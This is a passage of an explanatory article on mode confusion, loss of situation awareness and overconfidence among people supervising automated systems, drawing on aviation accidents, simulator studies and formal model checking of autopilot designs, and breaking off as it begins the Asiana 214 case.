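# Mode confusion, loss of situation awareness and the Dunning-Kruger effect in the use of automated systems

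## How people supervise automated systems

People who use or supervise automated systems can be wrong about the machine (mode confusion), the situation around it (loss of situation awareness), or their own grasp of either (the Dunning-Kruger effect). Mode confusion and situation awareness are terms from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. The Dunning-Kruger effect comes from social psychology, and the original tests involved no automation. The three do not form an established category, but they can all affect a person who no longer does a task by hand and must still judge whether a machine is doing it properly.

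Automation is any machine or program that does all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. A person usually still sets the goals, monitors the automation and intervenes when needed, which engineers call supervisory control. People who do this work include control-room operators in process plants, ships' officers, air-defence crews, drivers of cars with automatic steering and, more recently, programmers who hand work to AI tools. The airliner is a good example because its automation has distinct parts and a fixed place where the crew can read what each part is set to do.

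### The automated cockpit

Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022), a briefing note for pilots, covers three systems. The autopilot moves the control surfaces that pitch the nose up or down and roll the wings. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets engine power. The flight management system is a computer that holds the planned route, with its altitudes and speeds, and supplies targets to the other two. A further component, the flight director, calculates the pitch and bank the aircraft needs and shows them as bars on the pilot's display, so the pilot can follow the same guidance by hand.

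Control of airspeed shifts between the autopilot and the autothrottle during a flight. In a climb, the engines run at constant thrust, and the autopilot holds the airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. In cruise or on the final approach, the autopilot holds the altitude or the descent path, and the autothrottle holds the airspeed by adding or reducing power. A pilot who wants to know why the speed is falling therefore has to know which system is controlling it.

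Crews enter commands in two places. They use a panel of knobs and buttons for short-term instructions, such as a new heading from air traffic control, and a keyboard unit for changes to the stored flight plan. They read the result elsewhere, on the flight mode annunciator. SKYbrary's *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)* (2024) describes this as usually a strip across the top of the primary flight display, the screen that also shows attitude, speed and altitude. The annunciator lists the active vertical, lateral and thrust settings and the armed ones, which will take effect once some condition is met. Instructors tell pilots to look there after every button press, because pressing a button does not prove that the system has accepted the command.

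In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) described the pilot's role as shifting towards "manager and anomaly handler". The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance to airlines from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, treats the designated "pilot flying" as always controlling the aircraft, even when the autopilot is on.

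### What a supervisor has to know

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it behaves and what a given input does. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter mainly about light aircraft, gives the example of an autopilot with navigation and heading modes. In navigation mode the autopilot follows the route in the flight management system, while in heading mode it holds the compass heading the pilot has selected, regardless of the route. The autopilot is working correctly in both modes, and they look the same to the pilot as long as the route runs along the selected heading.

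A pilot uses a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves, to predict what the aircraft will do next. The FAA describes monitoring as comparing that picture with the instruments and acting on any difference. In one FAA example, a pilot changes an entry in the flight management system and expects a level right turn at constant speed. Instead, the aircraft starts to roll left, the power increases and the nose rises. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle and flies by hand, without first trying to work out what went wrong.

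People supervising an automated system need feedback, which is the information the system returns about its state and actions. Feedback can be present but weak. Woods and Sarter paraphrased one complaint from flight crews as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." They found that crews mostly discovered their misunderstandings when the aircraft moved unexpectedly, and seldom from the displays that could have warned them earlier.

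Calibration is the match between a person's confidence and their actual performance or knowledge. When a well-calibrated pilot feels 90 per cent sure of what the autopilot will do, the pilot is right about nine times in ten. Calibration matters in supervision because people check the automation when they doubt their understanding of it. A pilot who is certain but wrong about what the autopilot will do has no reason to check the annunciator.

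### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why supervising an automated system is harder than it looks. The paper deals mostly with process plants and reports no new experiment. She based her argument on earlier studies and on reasoning about what the job requires.

Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which in practice means monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Studies of plant operators found that experienced operators could move a process to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. A former expert who has only monitored for a long time may therefore perform like a beginner when taking over. This is a bad time to lack skill, because a takeover usually means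 that something is wrong with the process and that it needs unusual handling.

Operators also have difficulty knowing the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from a failed controller does not have that time and must act on minimal information.

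Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can detect problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and uses more variables, the operator cannot check those decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable. These problems lead to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

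Airbus, however, says the purpose of the automatic flight system is to relieve pilots of routine handling, which gives them time to consider the wider situation and solve problems. It advises crews to keep the autopilot and autothrust engaged throughout the flight, especially in poor weather or near an unfamiliar airport. Bainbridge's argument is compatible with that benefit, because it concerns how following such advice for years affects a pilot. The FAA now tells airlines to identify suitable occasions for hand flying on ordinary flights so that pilots stay proficient, which concedes much of her point.

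Forty years later Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, judged that Bainbridge's warnings still held and added five more for systems that learn from data. One of them, that AI was "still not that intelligent", described the software of early 2023, and the technology has since left it behind. The other four are more durable, because each predicts that the supervisor's position gets worse as the AI gets better:

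- People understand a learned system less well the more adaptive it is, because it has no readable rules and may change after they have formed a mental model of it.
- They become worse at compensating for its failures. With a machine of limited reliability people watch more closely at the moments when it tends to go wrong, and a more capable one takes away their sense of when those moments are.
- They cannot easily tell where its training data were thin or skewed, and so when not to use it. They also tend to start from its recommendation and then look for support.
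- Fluent language hides the cues, such as the source and age of a claim, by which readers normally judge how far to trust it.

The evidence on compensation and fluent language is uneven. On compensation, Endsley cited a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46 per cent believed that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, improved their situation awareness, while 45 per cent reported more complacency. These are self-reports, but Endsley allowed that both could be accurate, since a driver with less to do may see more at some moments and less at others. On fluent language, one test found that ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. The test assessed ChatGPT as it was then and did not measure whether readers believed the narratives. An assistant that names its sources also restores some of the missing cues.

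### Relying too much and too little

At one automated plant that Bainbridge knew of, night-shift operators turned off the automatic control and ran the process by hand unless managers stayed on site. People can evidently rely on automation too little as well as too much, and in 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms to describe how people use it. *Use* is the operator's voluntary choice to turn automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions; the word does not imply bad intent. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use of automation that would have helped. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. This is the leftover job that Bainbridge described, and Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can later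 promote both misuse and disuse.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, partly because real faults are rare. Suppose an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults and goes off wrongly in only 1 per cent of checks without a fault. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 checks, there will be about 100 false alarms for each true one. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will probably ignore the true one too. Parasuraman and Riley complained that designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults without considering how rare the fault is.

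Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than is warranted, even against contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms of it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system. The paper's plainest example, which involves no AI, is the UK Post Office's trust in a faulty accounting system. As a result, 736 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted, although a software error was far more likely than theft by hundreds of them.

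Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency therefore seems to be more a way of dividing limited attention, which sometimes fails, than a form of laziness.

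Automation bias and complacency are distinct from the three phenomena in the title. They describe how much weight people give to a machine's output and how often they check it. Mode confusion is a false belief about the machine's state, and even a diligent pilot can develop it by reading the annunciator correctly but misunderstanding what the mode does. People can also trust a machine too much without mode confusion, as did the officials who believed the Post Office's accounts. Complacency often precedes a loss of situation awareness, since people who stop monitoring a system soon stop knowing what it is doing, but a crew can also lose awareness because their workload is too high. Airbus lists complacency, over-reliance, poor understanding of mode changes, and absorption in programming the flight management system as separate factors found in incidents. However, its one statistic, based on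 figures from 1998–1999, combines errors in using the automatic flight system with lack of mode awareness. Airbus attributes more than 20 per cent of approach-and-landing accidents in part to the two together, and the share of either cannot be recovered from that total.

### Who is driving

SAE, an engineers' society, publishes a formal scale of how much of the driving task a road vehicle takes over. Kahn and colleagues summarise its six levels. At Level 0 the car has no driving automation. At Levels 1 and 2 it offers increasingly capable support, such as adaptive cruise control, but the human is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. At Level 3 the car drives itself but may prompt the person to take over. At Levels 4 and 5 it never needs a person to intervene, and it may not have a steering wheel.

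A Level 2 driver is in the position of Bainbridge's monitor, with little to do but full responsibility. Level 3 adds her takeover problem, because the driver may be attending to something else when the request to take control comes. The scale classifies how the driver and the system divide the work, without measuring whether the driver understands that division. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023, it described their Autosteer function as Level 2, but it was selling a related package as "Full Self-Driving Capability".

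### Three questions

Suppose a crew is descending at night towards an airport among hills, with the autopilot in heading mode because a controller has just given them a turn. If they believe it is following the stored route, they are wrong about what the machine is doing, which is mode confusion. If they know the mode but have lost track of how close the high ground is, they have lost situation awareness, which in Endsley's definition covers perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and projecting what comes next. A pilot may also be mistakenly confident of understanding the system or of being able to fly the approach by hand. The Dunning-Kruger effect concerns errors of this sort. In studies published in 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that the least skilled people overestimated their performance most, though psychologists still dispute the reason.

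The questions overlap. The autopilot's mode is part of the pilot's situation, so a crew with mode confusion has, strictly speaking, also lost some situation awareness.

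## What mode confusion is and how it arises

### From text editors to autopilots

Research on mode confusion grew out of the study of everyday slips. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) sorted about 1,000 unintended actions. He called it a *mode error* when a person misjudges the situation and does what would have been right in the situation they thought they were in.

The name came from text editors that had separate modes for entering text and giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and then lost the ability to undo the deletion. Such a user types what they intended and is wrong only about the mode. Norman's category was broader than later usage, since it included a person who answered a ringing telephone by bellowing "Come in". Most of his examples came from computers, however,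 and he already mentioned autopilots and digital watches as devices whose displays or buttons change meaning with the mode.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, stressed that a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the current mode and a machine on which the same action has different effects in different modes. They argued that the concept suited word processors better than cockpits. A simple text editor changes mode only when the user tells it to. The user works at their own pace and usually discovers a mistake quickly. An automatic flight system can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe state. It can fly for a long time without new input, so a wrong setting may have no visible effect until much later. Sarter and Woods therefore shifted the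 emphasis from the wrong action to mode awareness, the ability to track the current mode and anticipate what the system will do next.

Systems that change mode by themselves also make errors of omission possible. A writer who has lost track of a text editor's mode does no harm until they type something, which is an error of commission. But if an autopilot drops a planned level-off, the crew can err by doing nothing and letting the climb continue. To avoid this, they have to notice a change that neither pilot ordered and that they may have no reason to look for.

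### Error, confusion and surprise

Writers often use "mode error", "mode confusion" and "automation surprise" loosely. The terms are easier to distinguish if mode error refers to an action, mode confusion to a belief, and automation surprise to an event.

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives a household example of a mode error. A viewer is watching a film on a video recorder, using a remote control that also works the television. The phone rings and the viewer presses "mute", but nothing happens because the remote is still in video mode and "mute" works only in television mode.

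Their main example is a drive that Degani made on a rainy night. He set the cruise control at 40 miles an hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control without switching it off, and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged. He lifted his foot, expecting to coast down the ramp and around a curve. Just below 40 miles an hour, the cruise control began controlling the speed again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection. Degani's mode confusion was his belief that he alone was controlling the speed, and it had no effect while he was driving at 60. The automation surprise was the jolt on the ramp. His mistake was largely one of omission, because touching the brake or switching the system off would have prevented the surprise.

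Mode confusion often begins some time before the user is surprised. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) gives a small abstract example in which the system and the user's mental model diverge at the second input, but the user sees no unexpected response until the fourth. Confusion may also go unnoticed if the mode changes again before the difference shows. A surprise can also occur without mode confusion, for instance when a sensor fails and the system misbehaves even though the operator is right about which mode it is in.

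Bredereke and Lankenau complained that earlier work had never defined mode confusion rigorously, and proposed a definition based on surprise. Users are surprised when the system fails to do something their mental model requires, or does something the model rules out. Users may also know that their model is incomplete. A caller who dials a number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone and is surprised by neither, but would be surprised if the phone in their hand began to ring. On this definition, a vague mental model does not by itself lead to confusion if the user knows where it is vague.

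### Faulty models and opaque indications

Sarter and Woods named two sources of poor mode awareness, "buggy mental models" and "opaque indications". A pilot with a buggy mental model lacks a rule about how the modes work or has learned a wrong one. Some pilots know a rule but cannot use it when they need it, which Sarter and Woods called inert knowledge. In a simulator study of twenty airline pilots, a few could describe the active modes correctly afterwards but had not applied that knowledge during the flight. Sarter and Woods held designers responsible, because they had neither foreseen how much their systems would require pilots to know nor provided ways to learn and maintain that knowledge.

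Opaque indications are displays that show the automation's state in a form that takes effort to interpret. A pilot may have to combine entries from several displays to work out what the aircraft will do next. This is easy enough in cruise, but pilots tend to have to do it on a busy approach, when they have the least time.

Poor indications can confuse even someone who understands the system perfectly, as the cruise control shows. Andre and Degani pointed out that the car's controls looked the same whether the cruise control was merely switched on or was engaged and temporarily overridden. When the driver lifts their foot, the car slows steadily in the first case but only to the set speed in the second. Nothing in the car showed which would happen. A driver with a good memory could still have predicted it, but Andre and Degani held that a display should make remembering unnecessary.

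Several design features make faulty models and opaque indications more likely. One is a large number of modes. Sarter and Woods counted at least five methods of changing altitude in a highly automated cockpit, and a pilot has to know how each works, when to use it and how to switch smoothly between them. They recommended fewer modes but conceded that designers face pressure to add them, because customers want different things and the most efficient method varies with the circumstances.

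When designers add functions without adding controls, a single control can end up with several effects. In one airliner, pilots used the same display to enter a descent as either a vertical speed or an angle. Descents of 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost the same, although 2.5 degrees is much gentler at approach speeds. Bredereke and Lankenau attribute the 1992 crash of an A320 near Strasbourg to a mix-up of this kind, in which the crew intended 3.3 degrees and got 3,300 feet a minute.

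Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether pilots would notice that the autopilot was in the wrong descent mode. Twelve airline pilots flew simulated approaches using the angle mode, and on one approach an experimenter secretly triggered the vertical speed mode instead. Ten of them failed to detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path. Because the experimenter made the switch, the result shows how hard the error is to notice but not how often pilots make it.

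Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and her colleagues listed six design features that make mode errors more likely. Two are indirect mode transitions, which occur without an explicit command from the operator, and unintended side effects, where an input meant for one purpose also changes something else. The other four are ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, lack of feedback and limits on the operator's authority.

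Having several users adds a further difficulty, because two pilots can each enter commands without the other's agreement, and the effect of one pilot's input may depend on what the other did earlier. Sarter and Woods thought the problem was worst when two experienced people have developed different ways of using the same system.

### OPEN DESCENT and the Bangalore crash

The A320's OPEN DESCENT mode, in which the engines stay at idle, illustrates several of these features. As in a climb, the pitch of the nose controls the airspeed. This works well high up. Near the ground, a pilot who keeps the nose up to stay on the approach path will lose speed, and procedures prohibited the mode below 1,000 feet. Sarter and Woods listed three ways of entering it:

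- The pilot selects a lower altitude and pulls the altitude knob.
- The pilot pulls the speed knob while the aircraft is in another mode, EXPEDITE.
- The pilot selects a lower altitude while the system is levelling off at the one selected before. In this phase, altitude capture, turning the knob is enough.

Pulling the altitude knob explicitly requests a descent. Turning the knob has the same result, but only during altitude capture, which the system starts by itself. A pilot who has missed the start of capture will expect that turning the knob will only change a number.

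On 14 February 1990 an Indian Airlines A320 was approaching Bangalore in clear daylight. A captain under training was flying by hand while a check pilot beside him made the panel selections. FAA's *Airbus A320-231* reconstructs the approach from the recorders. At about 600 feet above the ground, the system began to capture an altitude of 3,300 feet above sea level, which the check pilot had probably selected earlier. Three seconds later the captain asked for a descent rate of 700 feet a minute. By about that time, the system had changed to OPEN DESCENT and was reducing thrust to idle. The captain was not following the flight director, which would have had him lower the nose, and the speed fell from 132 knots to 106 in 26 seconds.

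Eleven seconds after the change, the check pilot remarked that they had been in idle open descent "all this time". The captain switched off his own flight director. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors would have returned the autothrust to holding the speed, but the check pilot's stayed on and the engines stayed at idle. The aircraft hit a golf course 24 seconds after the remark, about 2,800 feet short of the runway, and 92 of the 146 people on board died.

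Bhat (1990), the judge who led the official inquiry, concluded in *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN* that what had set off the mode change could not be identified with certainty. The Indian government drew on his discussion to name a most probable cause, which was that the check pilot had turned the wrong one of two neighbouring knobs and selected an altitude of 700 feet, well below the runway, instead of a descent rate of 700 feet a minute. Airbus' *A320 Accident* (2022) uses a brief rise in thrust to infer a different sequence, in which the check pilot started to dial up the 6,000 feet needed for a possible go-around, saw that this had triggered a climb mode, and turned the knob back too far.

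Both explanations involve someone turning the altitude knob during capture. In Norman's scheme, turning the wrong knob would be a description error rather than a mode error. A description error is the right action performed on the wrong but similar object, as in one slip he collected, where someone put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup. Such a slip is minor in itself, and outside capture it would have changed the selected altitude without changing the mode. Airbus later removed the hazard by modifying the system so that, if a pilot changes the selected altitude during capture, it goes to vertical speed mode and keeps the current rate of descent.

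Sarter and Woods used Bangalore as their main example of a crew entering a mode without realising it, and the recorder data support this. However, the data contradict two details of their account. The crew discovered the mode 24 seconds before impact, not ten as Sarter and Woods wrote. They considered this too late to recover, but Bhat estimated that full thrust could still have saved the aircraft until about nine seconds before impact. The aircraft lost speed because the pilot did not descend steeply enough to keep it, whereas Sarter and Woods wrote that the automation descended steeply to maintain speed.

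The crew's failure to notice the mode therefore explains only the first eleven seconds. Bhat found that the cause was the pilots' failure to move the thrust levers "in spite of knowing" the mode. He thought they had spent the time trying to work out why the aircraft was in that mode, which is the question in the title of Sarter and Woods's paper on mode awareness, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Neither pilot mentioned the falling speed. Switching off one flight director had no effect on the thrust, so the crew may also have misunderstood how to leave the mode. But Bhat thought it likely that one of them had tried to switch off the other flight director and that it had failed to go off. The Bangalore accident is thus strong evidence of how an indirect transition can take a crew by surprise, but weaker evidence that mode confusion alone caused the crash.

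### "Kill the capture"

A case from a flight simulator isolates the mechanism better, because nothing else went wrong. Everett Palmer of NASA reported it from a study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. It is one of five altitude deviations from that study, and Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, retell it as follows:

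1. The crew had broken off an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet. A controller cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there.
2. The captain set 5,000 feet in the altitude window, which armed the altitude capture. The captain also selected vertical speed mode, with a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute.
3. At 4,000 feet the captain pressed the button for airspeed mode, in which the aircraft climbs at whatever rate keeps the chosen airspeed. The capture remained armed.
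4. Three seconds later the autopilot switched by itself to altitude capture mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. This change also disarmed the capture, since it was now under way, and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the armed section of the annunciator.
5. A tenth of a second later the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. The autopilot left altitude capture mode and returned to vertical speed mode, now with nothing armed to stop the climb.
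6. The aircraft passed through 5,000 feet, still climbing at about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the autothrottle. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The captain could not have read the annunciator and reacted to it in a tenth of a second. Pressing the airspeed button three seconds earlier had been harmless, and turning the vertical speed wheel then would have been too. The captain's explanation was also wrong, because the capture had armed properly and the later input had cancelled it. Operators can therefore learn from a surprise that their model of the system is wrong, but they may not learn which part is wrong.

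Rushby and colleagues represented both the captain's likely mental model and the autopilot as state machines. A state machine lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The captain's model has three states: climbing without a limit, climbing with a limit, and holding an altitude. In this model, the vertical speed and airspeed buttons determine how the aircraft climbs, and the capture determines where it stops. The autopilot has four states, because the limit can be either armed or being captured.

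| Event | Pilot's model | Real system |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms the capture | No limit → limit | No limit → armed |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | No change | Armed → capturing |
| Pilot selects vertical speed or airspeed mode during the climb | No change | No change if armed; capturing → no limit |
| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | Limit → hold | Capturing → hold |
| Pilot presses altitude hold | Any climb → hold | Any climb → hold |

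A useful mental model omits details that make no difference to the user. The pilot's model omits the capturing state, which makes no difference as long as the pilot touches nothing during the capture, because the aircraft levels off at 5,000 feet in both the model and the real system. But if the pilot selects vertical speed, arms the capture, lets the aircraft approach the selected altitude and then selects vertical speed again, the pilot's model ends up in the state "limit" while the real system is in the state "no limit".

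### Searching a design for surprises

A person can find this sequence by studying the table, but a real autopilot has far too many states for that. Model checking is a method from computer science in which a program explores every state that a design can reach. It covers many more situations than a simulator test, but it uses a crude substitute for the real pilot.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applied a checker called Murphi to the example. He described the autopilot with two variables, the current pitch mode and whether the capture was armed. A third variable recorded whether the pilot believed that a capture was active. He then wrote rules for the four buttons and for the events of nearing and reaching the selected altitude, and stated one condition that should always hold:

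pilot believes a capture is active = (capture is armed OR pitch mode is altitude capture)

Murphi applied the rules in different orders until the condition failed. It found the "kill the capture" sequence in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

Leveson and Palmer had already analysed the autopilot by hand, looking for the error-prone features on Leveson's list. They found the indirect transition and proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. When Rushby made that change and checked the design with Murphi, he found a new discrepancy. If the pilot pressed altitude hold during the climb, the system now disarmed the capture, but it was still armed in the pilot's model. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have unwanted effects, but they had not reported this one.

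Rushby then let altitude hold suspend the capture without disarming it, and Murphi found another problem. Early in the climb, a pilot could cancel the capture by pressing the capture button a second time. Once the system had entered altitude capture mode, the same press would disarm the capture, but the aircraft would still level off. Finally, Rushby made the system ignore the button in that mode, and Murphi found no errors.

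Rushby's rule blocks the button press in the pilot's model as well as in the autopilot. The two machines now agree because the pilot is assumed to know that the button does nothing during altitude capture, a phase that the original mental model left out. A pilot who had not learned this would still be surprised.

Other researchers have used formal methods differently. Ricky Butler and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to check an autopilot specification for consistency and safety, but they did not model the pilot separately. Degani and Michael Heymann modelled the machine and the user separately, then combined the models and searched for combinations that signal confusion. They also proposed checking whether the display gives the user all the necessary information, which would catch a problem like the one in Degani's car. In *Example of a Complementary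 Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) later combined the exhaustive search with simulations to find problems early in the design process.

Comparing a machine with a pilot's mental model requires a plausible version of that model, which can only be inferred. Bredereke and Lankenau describe the available methods, such as interviews and observation, as difficult and expensive. They also note that a person's model changes as they learn and forget, and that people use only part of it during a given task. Rushby instead used a generic model, drawn from training manuals or from what a reasonable user would expect. This is defensible for finding flaws, because a design that departs from a reasonable expectation deserves attention whether or not any particular pilot holds that expectation. Finding no discrepancies is less informative, because it shows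 only that the design agrees with the one model the analyst tried. Rushby also said that he did not know whether his simplified autopilot matched the real aircraft, so the further discrepancies he found are flaws in a specification and may not exist in any cockpit.

Rushby acknowledged that the method also cannot detect problems caused by overloaded attention or difficulty recalling the right model. Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson criticised explanations based on mode error more generally, arguing that operators also lack knowledge about their tasks and tend to notice evidence confirming the mode they already believe the system is in.

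*Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) describes a deeper division between researchers who explain these events by what one person knows and those who look at how people and machines make sense of a situation together. The Bangalore accident fits the second approach, since the thrust depended on two flight directors, one in front of each pilot. Rushby suggested that model checking could be extended to several operators who hold different models of the same situation, such as a pilot and an air traffic controller.

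## Mode confusion in aircraft, ships and weapons

### A simulated flight to San Francisco

Sarter and Woods ran a simulator study of twenty airline pilots to find out how well pilots understand the automated aircraft they fly. Each pilot flew for about an hour, from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in a fixed trainer for the Boeing 737-300. Fourteen already flew the aircraft on regular airline flights and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor in the other seat acted as the second pilot and air traffic control, and an observer behind them recorded what the pilot did.

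The researchers designed the scenario to bring out difficulties they had already found by surveying pilots and watching training sessions. Their probes were either events, such as the loss of a radio signal during the approach, or questions, which they asked in quiet phases of the flight without stopping the simulation.

Just before takeoff, each pilot was asked how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the 737's autothrottle drives the thrust levers to takeoff power and pushes them forward again if the pilot only pulls them back. At 64 knots it enters a mode called THR HOLD, in which it stops moving the levers and the pilot can move them freely. A pilot who abandons the takeoff at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle as well as pull back the levers.

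Sixteen of the twenty pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked whether they would do so, three realised that they should have mentioned it. These three knew how the system worked but had not applied the knowledge. The other thirteen did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff, although two of them said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. Only four pilots gave the right answer at once, and one of them thought disconnecting it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed connected.

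The pilots described this manoeuvre and did not fly it. In a real aborted takeoff a pilot would have a hand on the levers and might feel them creep forward, so the result measures knowledge better than it predicts accidents. Other parts of the flight did produce errors in action:

- Seven pilots entered a new target, such as a speed or a route, and at least once forgot to engage a mode that would use it. Five of the six trainees did this, nine times between them, but only two of the fourteen experienced pilots, once each.
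- Eight pilots engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not start down. Five of the eight were experienced.
- When the researchers cut off the glideslope signal, which guides the aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice. They were looking straight at the display, but the only sign of the failure was that some of its symbols had disappeared.

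The pilots also struggled to say how to leave the approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's signals, which they might have to do if a controller suddenly turned them away from other traffic. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. Another seven named at least one method that would have worked and at least one that would not. Six pilots wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would cancel the mode.

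The pilots did much better on routine tasks. Fewer than six had difficulty changing the route, entering a holding pattern or setting up a normal approach. Experience helped with only three of the tasks, and the pilots had most of their problems in situations that rarely arise in ordinary flying. Sarter and Woods suggested that pilots get by with a few well-practised methods, which hides the gaps in their knowledge even from themselves. One participant remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

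The sample was small, the pilots were volunteers, and the researchers chose probes they expected to be hard, so the percentages do not measure error rates on ordinary flights. But the results show that a qualified pilot can fly an automated aircraft competently for years while misunderstanding what some of its modes do.

### What the counts show

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group later looked for such errors in airline operations, updating a 1996 FAA study. Its members came from regulators, airlines, manufacturers and research, and included Sarter and Woods. In the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), the group concluded that mode confusion continued to occur, although manufacturers had improved some displays and airlines had put more emphasis on modes in training. It drew on several data sets, each with its own weakness.

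| Data | Number examined | Finding on modes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident reports | 26 | Mode selection errors in 27 per cent | The group included only accidents that involved control of the flight path |
| Reports on major incidents | 20 | No mode selection errors | Investigators may have lacked the data to identify them |
| Voluntary incident reports, mostly 2002–2007 | 734 | Several errors in selecting vertical and lateral modes | Crews choose what to report, and write from memory |
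| Observers' narratives of normal flights | Over 2,200 | Use of modes contributed to more than 40 per cent of poor or marginal ratings, both in the climb and in the descent | The group had only narratives in which the observer had rated the use of automation as poor, marginal or outstanding |

The accident figure is uncertain. Twenty-seven per cent of 26 accidents is seven, but an appendix to the same report lists two mode selection errors in the accidents. One was a misunderstanding of how the aircraft reacts to a vertical navigation mode in a descent, and the other was a lack of knowledge about how the autopilot combines with a pilot's own inputs. Both figures could be right if the appendix lists kinds of error rather than events. In either case the number is small, and errors in flying by hand were far more common, occurring in over 60 per cent of the same accidents.

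Mode confusion also differs from mode selection errors in that it can follow a mode change that nobody selected. The airlines the group interviewed said such changes were common. In one example, the aircraft cannot keep to both the planned descent path and the speed, so the system stops following the path and holds the speed.

The narratives of normal flights are more informative about the consequences of mode problems. They came from a programme in which trained observers sat in on 9,155 flights around the world. In climbs rated poor or marginal, mode selection played a part about as often as programming of the flight management system (41 and 44 per cent), but it was about twice as likely to be linked to an adverse consequence (21 against 10 per cent). In the descent and landing phase, 70 per cent of the mode problems had an adverse consequence. However, these consequences ranged from leaving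 the assigned altitude to extra workload, and included the confusion itself.

The observers also found that crews could follow the procedures for calling out and cross-checking modes and still become confused. The crews who avoided confusion worked out beforehand what a selection would lead to and briefed each other in more detail than the rules required. This supports Sarter and Woods's view that mode awareness depends on anticipation.

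None of these figures can be converted into a rate of mode confusion per flight, because the accidents and narratives were selected samples and the number of voluntary reports depends on changes in the airline system as well as on pilots' behavior. Reports of aircraft straying sideways from their route, for example, peaked in 2005 and 2006, and the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group linked the peak to new departure routes at Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth. Confusion that ends before anything happens seldom leaves a record. After a fatal crash, investigators can usually establish which mode the aircraft was in, but they have to infer what the crew believed.

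In a Boeing survey of airline pilots worldwide, which the group cites, 61 per cent reported repeated difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system during their first six months on their current aircraft. Only 25 per cent felt that training had prepared them adequately, and some asked for more practice with automation surprises and changes between modes. But such surveys record only the difficulties that pilots know about. Sarter and Woods found more problems in the simulator, and more serious ones, than their earlier survey had led them to expect, especially among the experienced pilots.

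### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) interviewed the surviving pilots, so the evidence about what they believed is unusually good.

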